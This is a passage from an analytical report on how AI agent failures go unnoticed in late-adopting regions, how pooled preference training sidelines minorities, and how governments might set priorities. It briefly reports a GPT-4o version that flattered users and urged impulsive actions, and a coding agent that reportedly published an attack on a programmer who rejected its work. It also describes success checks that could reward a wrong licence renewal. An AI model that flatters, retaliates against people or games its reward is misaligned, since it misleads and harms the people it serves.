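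Low reporting also hides some harms more than others. *Safety Profile of Medicines Used for the Treatment of Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis* notes that poorer countries report relatively more reactions to drugs for infections. Because these countries file few reports overall, problems with those drugs are less visible in the global data. Failures of agents that make mobile-money payments could be similarly hard to see, because most of these agents' users would live where few failures get reported.

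### Facebook in Myanmar

Millions of people in Myanmar came online in the years after 2013, many of them mainly through Facebook. The company couldn't keep up with reviewing their posts. Steve Stecklow reported for Reuters in 2018 that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. By mid-2018, about 60 contractors were reviewing content from 18 million users, or one for every 300,000. Software helped little, partly because many phones in Myanmar encoded Burmese text in a non-standard way.

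During those years, people used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2017 a military campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators later called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, and the company accepted that it had not done enough. Local organisations had been sending examples of the posts directly to Facebook's staff. A high share of the harm was therefore noticed, but the response failed because too few people at the company could read the posts and act on them.

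Like Facebook in Myanmar, an AI agent can gain millions of users in a language before its developer employs enough people who read that language, so forecasters should ask developers how many users they have for each reviewer who reads the local language. Forecasters can't use the Myanmar case to estimate how often agents will fail, because hate speech is deliberate and most agent failures are not.

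### How agents perform in other languages

In July 2025, government AI safety institutes from several countries, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, published a joint test of agents in English and other languages. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Agents behaved slightly more safely in English, and people who read the transcripts often disagreed with the grades a language model had given. The institutes were mainly trying out test methods, so their results are weak evidence for the size of any language gap.

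The *MAPS* benchmark (Hofman et al., 2025) provides more systematic evidence. It consists of 805 agent tasks translated from English into eleven languages. Agents completed fewer tasks and were less secure in those languages than in English, and the losses were larger when more of the task's text had been translated. A tax return in Amharic would therefore probably be harder for an agent than a programming task with instructions in Amharic, because most of the code would still be in English.

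These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Translated tasks also leave out local websites, identity systems and payment services, so the real difference between regions could be larger than the measured one. The results are consistent with a higher failure rate in Region B, but no published test establishes that the rate is double.

### People harmed by agents they did not choose

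A country with few agent users could still have many people exposed to agents' decisions. For example, a welfare office might use an agent to review claims, or a bank might use one to freeze suspicious accounts. The people affected usually notice the harm because their money stops. They are much less likely to know that software made the decision, so their complaints look like ordinary disputes with a bank or government office.

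Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented example, although it used simple automation instead of AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared welfare records with tax records and often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six. The calculation would show income of A$1,000 a fortnight even in the months without work, and the government would demand that the person repay the benefits. It unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

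Many of them knew the figures were wrong, and some challenged them. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, correctly ruled that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. His tribunal did not publish decisions of that kind, so other claimants and their lawyers couldn't use his findings. The government did not appeal, and it kept the scheme running for more than two years after his first ruling.

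The AIID contains a few recent cases of harm to non-users. Atherton lists a woman from Tennessee who reportedly spent months in jail after a facial-recognition error, and a state licensing office whose AI phone line failed to serve callers in Spanish. In another case, a coding agent reportedly published a post attacking a programmer who had rejected its work. The programmer helps maintain a widely used programming tool, and the technology press covered the dispute. The press would be much less likely to cover an agent's rejection of someone's rental application.

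Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. This is the kind of harm least likely to reach a database, because each customer sees only their own refusal and nobody sees the pattern. Similarly, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, and every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than the child. To estimate harm to non-users, forecasters should look at complaints to banks, ombudsmen and tribunals as well as AI databases.

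### Which failures early users fix for everyone

Late adopters might need to notice fewer failures, because earlier users have already helped to correct the product. This is true of faults that both groups encounter. If an agent deletes files without asking, users in region A will soon find out, and the fix will also protect region B.

The benefit doesn't extend to failures that depend on local conditions. Suppose half of region B's failures come from faults it shares with region A and half from its own language, websites and payment systems. If the developer fixes 90% of the shared faults, failures per 10,000 sessions fall from 1 to 0.1 in region A and from 2 to 1.1 in region B. Both regions are safer, but the agent now fails 11 times as often in region B as in region A, up from twice as often. An average across both regions wouldn't show this gap, because region A has 98% of the sessions.

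Ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, has the same kind of local risk. It can cause fatal brain reactions in people with very high levels of the parasite *Loa loa*, which is endemic only in Central Africa. Campillo, Boussinesq and colleagues (2021), in *Serious adverse reactions associated with ivermectin*, found 208 reports of serious reactions from sub-Saharan Africa and 459 from elsewhere. Brain disorders appeared in 15% of the African reports and 5% of the others. The drug also has some risk elsewhere, but using it only in Europe would never have revealed the danger to people with heavy *Loa loa* infections.

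An official whom Menang and colleagues interviewed said that many poorer countries copy safety decisions from richer ones. Copying works for risks that the countries share, and it saves money. A government could reasonably rely on foreign tests of whether an agent requests confirmation before making a payment, but it would need its own tests of whether the agent handles the national tax form correctly.

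Corrections also reach private copies of open-weight models slowly, and people on free plans may get a cheaper model with different faults. A new model can bring new failures for everyone, so adopting late does not protect against those.

### What developers can see without reports

Developers can also look for failures in their telemetry without waiting for complaints. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect comprehensive data on incidents in their own systems, but that outsiders can't analyse internal records and that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

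Published data are a poor guide to which failures a company can see. In its country data, Anthropic drops any category with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts, and it omits countries with fewer than 200 conversations from many of its figures. These rules protect users' privacy and avoid unreliable estimates, but they hide rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, it would take about 150,000 conversations from one country to reach the 15-conversation minimum. India, one of the largest markets for Claude, supplied roughly 72,000 of the million conversations that Appel and colleagues analysed. In a country with exactly 200 conversations, a type of failure would have to affect at least 7.5% of them to appear.

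None of this limits Anthropic's internal monitoring, which can use far more data. If a developer scanned all of region B's 2 million sessions and caught half of the failures, it would find 200 a year, compared with the 0.4 that reach a public record. Central monitoring is therefore the best reason to doubt that late adopters' failures will go unnoticed.

However, somebody still has to tell real failures from false alarms. If the monitor also flags 1% of successful sessions, it will produce about 20,000 false alarms alongside the 200 failures, so only about one flag in a hundred will be a real failure. Reviewers need to read the local language and know what a correct form looks like. Without enough such reviewers, the developer would be in Facebook's position in Myanmar. The monitor may also catch fewer failures in languages that the underlying model handles badly.

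Some failures leave no trace in telemetry. When an agent renews the wrong class of licence, the log shows a completed form and an accepted payment. The driver may discover the problem at a police check a year later, and the developer will learn of it only if she connects it to the agent and complains. When a landlord uses an agent to screen tenants, a rejected applicant has no account with the developer through which to complain.

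Central monitoring also does not cover private copies of open-weight models. If half of a region's sessions run on them, a developer that caught every failure in its own service would still miss half the sessions.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that a developer's published incident counts partly reflect how much it invests in detection. A developer that hires Swahili-speaking reviewers might then report three times as many failures in Kenya, even if its agent has not become worse.

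### Estimating the detection rate for a real region

A forecaster can estimate the number of sessions from surveys of agent use, and the failure rate by having local speakers run common tasks. About 300 test runs give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of sessions. Finding rarer faults requires logs from real use. At region B's failure rate, auditors would need to read 15,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, assuming they recognised every one they read. Learning of a failure through public reports would take a thousand times as many sessions.

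An audit can also measure the detection rate. If auditors find 50 failures and the affected users had noticed 5 of them but publicly reported none, the share noticed is about 10%. The share of noticed failures that users report is still unknown, because there could be no reports out of five even if users report almost half of the failures they notice. A survey of several hundred users who had noticed a failure, asking what they did next, would measure this share better.

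Where two databases cover the same region, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both, a method epidemiologists call capture–recapture. Suppose one database has 60 incidents from a region, another has 120, and 40 appear in both. The second database therefore contains two-thirds of the first one's incidents. If it contains two-thirds of all incidents, the total is 180, and 40 are missing from both. The AIID and the OECD monitor draw on much of the same news, so they tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total would probably be higher than the estimate. The method can't count failures that had no chance of reaching the press.

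African incidents will probably still make up less than 3% of the OECD monitor's new entries in 2028 (80% chance), even if agent use in Africa grows quickly. Africa's share of AIID entries is harder to predict, since one editor searching local news for a few months could change it noticeably. Both shares count only recorded incidents, so African users could experience many more failures by then without either share rising.

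## Tracing whose feedback shapes the training of agents

People can shape an agent without reporting a failure, because developers also learn from paid judgements, ratings and ordinary use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order of training. The developer first trains a model on examples of good answers, written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

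Developers publish rules about whose data they may use, but very little about where the people who provide each kind of feedback live. Most claims about where training feedback comes from are therefore inferences.

### Paid annotators

Annotators are paid to compare answers or write good ones. OpenAI gave an unusually full account of its annotators in 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues described the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors did the work, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

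These annotators followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers. If researchers told annotators to prefer whichever attempt by an agent finished a task with fewer questions, an annotator in Manila who would want the agent to ask before paying would still mark the quicker attempt as better. In a count of annotators by country, her judgement would be attributed to the Philippines, although somebody in San Francisco chose the preference she applied. Annotators' own views presumably still affected many of the harder cases, since InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

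A few people can supply a lot of data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early public dataset from Anthropic contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 annotators, an average of almost 1,500 each. The dataset doesn't identify who made which comparison, so nobody can check whether annotators from different places disagreed.

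There is less evidence about where annotators live now. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI, but OpenAI used those labels to train a filter, not to compare answers. As agents take on professional tasks, developers need accountants and programmers to judge the results, which probably moves some of the work to richer countries.

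### User ratings and product experiments

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The resulting version of GPT-4o was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

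The tests before launch had mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It later concluded that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal based on them, combined with several other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were released together, we can't tell from this episode how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the ratings. It is still good evidence that ratings can change a model's behaviour for everyone, including people who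 never rate anything.

OpenAI didn't publish where the raters lived, so the episode isn't evidence that one country's users had more influence than another's. But late adopters would probably supply few ratings. Suppose 10% of an agent's users live in one region, and each does half as many tasks as users elsewhere and rates half as large a share of them. They would supply 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 ratings for every 90 from everyone else, or 2.7% of the total.

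A/B tests can affect late adopters even if the developer doesn't train on any ratings, because the average result helps decide which version everybody gets. If a change raises approval by 1 percentage point among 97% of users and lowers it by 10 points among the other 3%, average approval rises by 0.67 points, and the developer will probably launch the change. To reliably detect a fall from 70% to 60% in the smaller group, the test would need about 350 of its members on each version, or about 12,000 randomly selected users on each.

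### Conversations and the rules for using them

Developers can also train on the conversations themselves. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation. Codex has a separate setting for training on full working environments, which would reveal much more about how an agent did a task than the chat alone. OpenAI doesn't train on business accounts unless the organisation opts in.

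Anthropic's rules are similar. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company uses chats and coding sessions from personal accounts if the user allows it, and may train safety systems on conversations it flagged for review. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Anthropic moved to an opt-out system in August 2025. The study examined 28 documents from six developers and found that Google and Meta could also train on chats but gave no clear way to refuse.

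Whether Microsoft trains on Copilot chats depends on the user's country. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, which announced the training, excluded the European Economic Area until further notice. Office Watch's *Is Microsoft using your data to train Copilot AI* quotes a longer list of exclusions that also includes Brazil, Canada, China, Nigeria, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Vietnam, but not India, Kenya or the United States. The list may have changed since, although Microsoft still withholds Copilot's personalisation features in six of the countries on it.

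Such exclusions protect privacy but also remove people from the training data. If the excluded countries account for 40% of conversations and the United States for 20%, Americans will supply a third of the remaining conversations. Copilot's training excludes conversations from both Nigeria and Germany, although only Nigeria is a late-adopting country.

Excluding business accounts from training may give late-adopting regions a larger share of the training data than their share of use. Suppose one region supplies 98% of an agent's sessions, half of them through business accounts, and another supplies 2%, all through personal accounts. The smaller region then supplies 2 of every 51 sessions available for training, or 3.9%, nearly double its share of use. Nobody outside the developers knows how large this effect is.

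Published usage figures give a rough idea of which countries' conversations could be used for training. In the data from Appel and colleagues, the United States supplied 21.6% of Claude conversations, three times as many as India and almost six times as many as Brazil. The same ratios would hold in the training data if people in each country were equally likely to permit training. Daepp and Slaughter found that many people write in English where models handle their own language badly, so a developer could have plenty of data from a country and still learn little about its languages.

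A developer with permission to use conversations might train directly on millions of them or use a few thousand to decide which faults to fix, so we can't tell from the permission alone how much the conversations matter.

### How pooling hides a minority

Most training on preferences starts from the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that:

probability of preferring A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

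A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's comparisons of answers how to score new ones. The probability that a person prefers one answer to another is calculated from the difference between their scores, with no term for who is choosing. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73%.

Suppose answer A is an agent's attempt that pays a bill at once, and answer B is one that pauses for approval. A group that supplies 97% of the comparisons prefers A 70% of the time, while a group that supplies 3% prefers it only 10% of the time. The pooled preference for A is:

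0.97 × 70% + 0.03 × 10% = 68.2%

A single reward model fitted to these data gives A a lead of ln(0.682 ÷ 0.318), or 0.76. A reward model fitted only to the smaller group, who prefer B nine times out of ten, would give B a lead of 2.2. Everyone, including that group, gets an agent trained to favour A.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a moderate majority into near-uniform behaviour. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model chose A half the time, the odds of A after training are e^(0.76 ÷ β) to 1. With β at 1, the agent chooses A 68% of the time, in line with the pooled preference. With β at 0.1, it chooses A more than 99.9% of the time.

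Collecting comparisons in proportion to population might not help. The pooled preference would fall to 50% only once the smaller group supplied a third of all comparisons, so a developer could double or triple that group's share and still get the same agent.

Pooling also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with enough data a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins against the others. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for poorer students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the information. Similarly, a pause before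 payment might delay most people by five seconds but save a few people a week's income.

### Methods for mixed populations

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes several alternatives to a single reward model. Some methods train a separate reward model for each segment of the population, and others estimate an individual's preferences from a few choices.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested how badly a single reward model serves a minority. It used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes and varied their sizes. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

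| Majority : minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A ratio of two to one was enough to make the predictions for the minority worse than a coin toss.

Their own method starts with several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model to do better for whichever group it currently serves worst. Judged by one group's preferences, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, and by the other's, 60%. With a single reward model and a majority-to-minority ratio of ten to one, the figures were 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority, so in this case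 the majority lost nothing under the new method. Real populations rarely divide so neatly into two groups, and GPT-4 also judged these answers.

A pooled preference of 68.2% could come from the two groups above or from a population in which everyone prefers A 68.2% of the time, so the pooled figure alone is not enough to sort people into groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two answers cannot reveal hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three are necessary. It also helps to record which annotator made each choice, as Chakraborty and colleagues did.

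Always putting the worst-served group first can make results worse for everyone else if that group is tiny and has extreme preferences. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise for developers who use AI to predict most preferences and can collect only some human judgements. Their method scores each possible human judgement by multiplying three things: how much error it would probably remove, how much priority the developer gives that person's group, and how poorly the data represent the person so far. At the settings they tested, removing the same amount of error counts about four times as much for a person whose representation in the data scores 0.6 out of 1 as for a person whose representation scores 0.9.

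With human judgements for 20% of comparisons, the method closed 75–86% of the accuracy gap between training only on AI predictions and training entirely on correct labels. That test used synthetic profiles rather than real people. The method estimates errors by comparing one model's predictions with those of other models, so it could overlook a population that all of them misjudge in the same way.

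### Datasets that measure disagreement between countries

These methods need data from people who differ. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, was the first large attempt to collect such data. It has 27,172 comparisons from conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 models. But over 40% of the participants were from the United States or the United Kingdom, and only 1% of the comparisons were in a language other than English.

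Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used PRISM to train reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. A general reward model predicted people's choices correctly 58.6% of the time on average. Further training on each country's own data raised this to 62.1%. Their method, which focuses on choices the general model got wrong but gives less weight to extreme disagreements, reached 63.4%. Local data therefore accounted for most of the gain. In South Africa, however, ordinary training on local data reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 61.8%.

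Community Alignment, a dataset Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, is larger and less dominated by English. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% are in languages other than English. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see how much people disagree.

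The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people, chosen to represent the same five countries. For each everyday question, people picked their favourite of four answers. Some answers reflected traditional values and others secular ones, or emphasised security over self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 leading models answered the same questions in English, almost all their answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

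This uniformity limits what annotators can teach a model. If both answers to a grieving user are secular, an annotator who wants a religious one cannot choose it. With the usual method of generating answers, only 15% of sets of four included one with traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers that reflected diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Models that they trained on these more varied answers learned to express the chosen values, while models trained on PRISM's original answers barely changed. For agents, the equivalent problem would be two attempts at a licence renewal that both pay without pausing, because annotators in every region would then be unable to vote for a pause.

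Other projects try to reach more countries without hiring annotators in each. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used answers that 2,000 people in 20 countries gave to an existing values survey to generate about 500,000 synthetic comparisons. The team trained models for five countries, which reduced average error on a separate cultural survey by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). In a blind test, people in India, Brazil and Japan chose the adapted model's answer over the original's as more typical of their country 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone wasn't statistically significant. The test used questions on which the models differed most, so the advantage in everyday use is probably smaller.

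The adapted models also differed from each other much less than the countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between countries. The researchers couldn't recruit enough people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe for the blind test, which suggests that synthetic data may be hardest to check in the places that most need it. Matching a country's average can also conflict with other aims, since the survey answers include the view that men have more right to a job than women.

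AI judges are a doubtful substitute for people whose feedback is missing. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared a small model's internal representations of the answers that PRISM's participants chose with those of the answers they rejected. The two were clearly distinct before preference training and much less so afterwards. If larger models behave the same way, training on one population's preferences makes a model worse at recognising another's.

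Governments can collect people's preferences themselves. France runs a public website, described in *compar:IA* (2026), where people compare models' answers in French. The project plans to add other European languages that have little data, aiming for tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each. Groups elsewhere could reuse its software.

All these datasets are about chatbot answers. They show that people want different things from AI, both across and within countries, but they don't show whether, for example, Brazilians and Italians disagree about when an agent should ask before making a payment.

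### Training on whether a task succeeded

Developers increasingly train agents on results instead of people's opinions. A program checks whether the code passes its tests or the booking appears in the database, and rewards the agent if it does. DeepSeek described this approach for mathematics and programming in its 2025 paper on the R1 model. Whether a program runs doesn't depend on raters' preferences, so this approach seems to avoid the problem of a majority's preferences outweighing a minority's when feedback is pooled.

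But somebody still has to choose the tasks, the websites and the languages. For example, WebArena is a widely used set of 812 web tasks released in 2023. Its sites include an online shop, a discussion forum, a code repository and a map of the north-eastern United States, all in English. Researchers built it as a test, though some have since trained agents on it. Leading developers don't publish the full list of tasks they train their agents on, so the claim that those tasks also favour English and American websites is an inference. Agents' weaker results on translated tasks, described earlier, fit that inference but have other possible causes.

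Somebody also has to define success for each training task. If the check for a licence renewal is only that the site accepted a payment, an agent that renews the wrong class of licence earns full reward. If the simulated user never answers questions, an agent that stops to ask for approval always fails, so training would teach agents not to pause even though nobody had expressed that preference.

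Adding tasks from a neglected region may not be enough to improve an agent that almost always fails at them. In one common training method, group relative policy optimisation, the agent tries the same task several times and learns from the differences between its better and worse attempts. If every attempt fails, it learns nothing from that task. With eight attempts at a task and a 50% success rate, the agent gets a mix of successes and failures 99% of the time. If it succeeded at Amharic tax forms only 1% of the time, it would get a mix 8% of the time, and so would rarely learn from them. Developers can compensate with easier tasks or human demonstrations, but only if they decide that the language is worth the expense.

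Some training in English will also help other users. An agent that learns to recover from an error page on an American website has probably learned something useful for a Kenyan one, but it is less likely to learn from that training that a Kenyan customer expects to pay by mobile money.

Developers could draw new training tasks from recorded use, such as the Codex environments that users agree to share. Those tasks would resemble the work of the heaviest users, so late adopters would have little influence even over training that doesn't rely on people's opinions. No published evidence shows how often developers do this.

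Outsiders can test whether an agent suits a region without seeing its training data. They could ask 300 people there whether an agent should pause before various payments, then count how often the agent pauses in the same situations. With that many people, each survey answer would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A large mismatch would show that the agent doesn't suit the region, whichever part of training was responsible. Developers could identify that part by publishing the languages and countries behind each training signal, but there is probably only about a 20% chance that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will do so for a leading agent by the end of 2028.

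## Setting governance priorities when adoption is uneven

Regulators, developers and donors can't check every agent in every country, so they have to decide where to start. In the earlier example of two invented regions, region A had 10,000 failures in a year and 100 reports, while region B had 400 failures and 0.4 reports. That left about 9,900 failures unreported in A and about 400 in B. But A also had 50 times as many sessions, so the rate of unreported failures was 99 per million sessions in A and 200 in B. Ranking by total harm would therefore put A first, but ranking by harm per session would put B first.

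### Five rules for ranking the same two regions

Other reasonable rules disagree too. The table adds three.

| Rule | Region A | Region B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported failures this year | 9,900 | 400 | A |
| Unreported failures per million sessions | 99 | 200 | B |
| Unreported failures, weighted by income | 9,900 | 8,000 | A, narrowly |
| Unreported failures six years from now | 17,500 | 25,600 | B |
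| Cost of preventing one more failure | $2,000 | $250 | B |

Ranking regions by total harm gives everyone's loss the same weight, and it is hard to object to when an intervention costs the same in each region. But total harm depends mostly on how many people use agents. A region with few users ranks near the bottom however badly the agent works there, and it moves up only after many people have been harmed.

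Harm per session is closer to how people judge an airline's safety, because carrying few passengers doesn't make an airline safer. Someone who opens the agent in region B faces twice the risk of someone in region A. Ranking regions by this rate is unreliable for very small populations, since two failures in 5,000 sessions would put a third region ahead of both. It also leaves out people who didn't use the agent themselves, such as a tenant whom a landlord's agent rejected.

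The income-weighted row assumes that a typical wage is $4,000 a month in A and $200 in B, and that a dollar matters 20 times as much to someone with a twentieth of the income. A mistaken payment of $50 is 25% of a month's wage in B and 1.25% in A. If people in B also make payments a twentieth as large, the two effects cancel and A is far ahead again.

It is natural to set priorities by future harm when a measure takes years to build, as a testing institute does. The table is based on sessions growing by 10% a year in A and doubling every year in B. If they grow by only 50% a year in B, B will have about 4,600 unreported failures in six years and A will still come first. An error in the adoption forecast can therefore change which one comes first.

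The last row assumes that the developer has already made the cheap fixes for A. The next fix for A costs $2 million and prevents 1,000 failures, whereas spending $50,000 on testing the agent with B's tax website would prevent 200. For a developer or donor with a fixed budget, cost per failure prevented is probably the best default, and it can include income weights. The main danger is that money goes to preventing whichever failures are easiest to count. Region B's government has no say over A, so it has to choose among measures at home, and people disagree about which should come first.

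### Widen access first

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video to an AI safety summit that the United Nations and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI services, so it would gain from faster adoption.

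The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* makes a similar but more qualified case. It predicts that most developing countries will gain more from adapting existing systems to local languages and needs than from building their own leading models. Small, single-task tools can already help farmers and health workers where bandwidth is poor. The need is large in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and where some 900 million people are offline.

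Delaying adoption also causes harm, although no incident database records it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that advises the UN, describes a programme in India in which AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and saved thousands from preventable blindness. Wider use would also give late adopters a larger share of the feedback that shapes training.

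Sceptics can also cite the Indian programme, because it worked alongside an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment after screening. People who receive an agent but can't check its work or reverse its mistakes are in a much weaker position. Supporters of wider access can reasonably answer that narrow tools limit the damage, since an app that misidentifies a crop disease can't take money from someone's bank account, but this defence doesn't cover agents that make payments.

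### Build safeguards before access

The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, told the Bridgetown summit that AI companies should have to let her government cut off their models in an emergency as a condition of the sale. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a video message that companies should have to accept safety principles before they get access to markets.

The case for acting before harm is proven is strongest where a country has little capacity to respond after something goes wrong. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited these figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Waiting for proof is also risky because AI changes faster than researchers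 can study it. The UN panel calls this an evidence dilemma, since the evidence may come too late to act on.

A power to cut off an agent helps only if the government knows when to use it. With 0.4 reports a year, region B's government would rarely have a reason to use it. The power also doesn't apply to private copies of open-weight models, which people may use if approved products arrive late. And a developer that dislikes a small country's conditions can decline to sell there.

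Small countries could reduce the last problem by agreeing on the same conditions. They could also restrict what agents do instead of who gets them. For example, an agent could fill in forms from the first day but pay no more than $20 at a time until it passes local tests. If each of region B's 400 failures a year were a single mistaken payment, the cap would limit the annual loss to $8,000.

### Regulate the few developers

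Very few organisations build the models that agents run on. According to the UN panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States and China therefore accounted for 88% of them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council on 24 November that the companies that build these systems must be held accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

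When a developer fixes a fault in its product, everyone who uses the product is protected. Suppose, as before, that half of region B's failures come from faults it shares with region A. A rule that made the developer fix 90% of the shared faults would prevent 9,000 failures a year in A and 180 in B, without any action in B. Even someone who cared only about region B might therefore start with such a rule.

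But region B would still have 220 failures, and 200 of them would come from its own language, websites and payment systems. A regulator in Washington or Beijing has little reason to look for those failures. One remedy is to require developers to test their agents and count failures separately in each country where they sell them.

The political obstacle is harder to remove. In September 2026 President Trump brought together leading executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The UN panel says that AI companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mostly see the data those companies choose to share. Other governments can make market access conditional on better rules, but only those with large markets have much leverage.

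### Build local capacity to test and report

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues ahead of the AI summit India hosted in February 2026. In it he linked AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and to the readiness of institutions. The UN panel avoids recommending policies, but it suggests that national and regional safety institutes may help.

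Local people can find faults that nobody else is looking for. According to the panel, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little online text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local patterns of misuse, such as a mobile-money scam in an East African language. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises a second publication by the panel, describes test sets built with native speakers as a way for countries to check systems for themselves. These test sets are also a good investment, because a ministry can reuse them on every new version of every agent. The panel considers data the most reusable part of a country's AI capacity and the part that now gets the least investment, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports.

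Some of the people who could do this work are already in place. IDRC, Canada's development research agency, describes a growing network of African AI laboratories, and researchers from laboratories in Uganda and South Africa sit on the UN panel.

A local institute can find a fault but usually can't repair it, so if the developer ignores the finding, the fault is documented but not fixed. Drug regulators in poorer countries have similarly received reports that nobody had the procedures to analyse. An institute is also expensive for a country with few users. Neighbouring countries that use the same languages and payment services could share one, and it would be harder for a developer to ignore an institute that represents several markets.

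Few people hold only one of these views. Guterres, for example, called at Bridgetown for independent evaluation of advanced models, and he has also proposed a global fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries. People disagree mainly about what to fund first. On the invented figures, rules for developers would prevent far more failures across the two regions combined, but testing the agent with B's tax website would prevent slightly more in region B (200 a year against 180). Region B's government can also begin the tests without waiting for the US or Chinese government, so it should probably fund the tests first and cap the agent's payments until the agent passes.

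### Would existing institutions catch a local failure?

Suppose a trader in Freetown, Sierra Leone, asks an agent in Krio to pay a supplier, and the agent sends the money to a stranger's mobile account.

The European Union has the nearest thing to a legal reporting duty. Its AI Act will require companies that place high-risk AI systems on the European market to report serious incidents, and the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025. In July 2026, the UN panel still described this as a future duty. Even once it applies, regulators are unlikely to learn of the trader's loss through it, because she isn't in the European market and one lost payment may not count as serious. She would benefit only if the same fault also harmed Europeans and the developer fixed it everywhere. The OECD's incident monitor relies on news coverage, which a single lost payment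 in Freetown is unlikely to receive.

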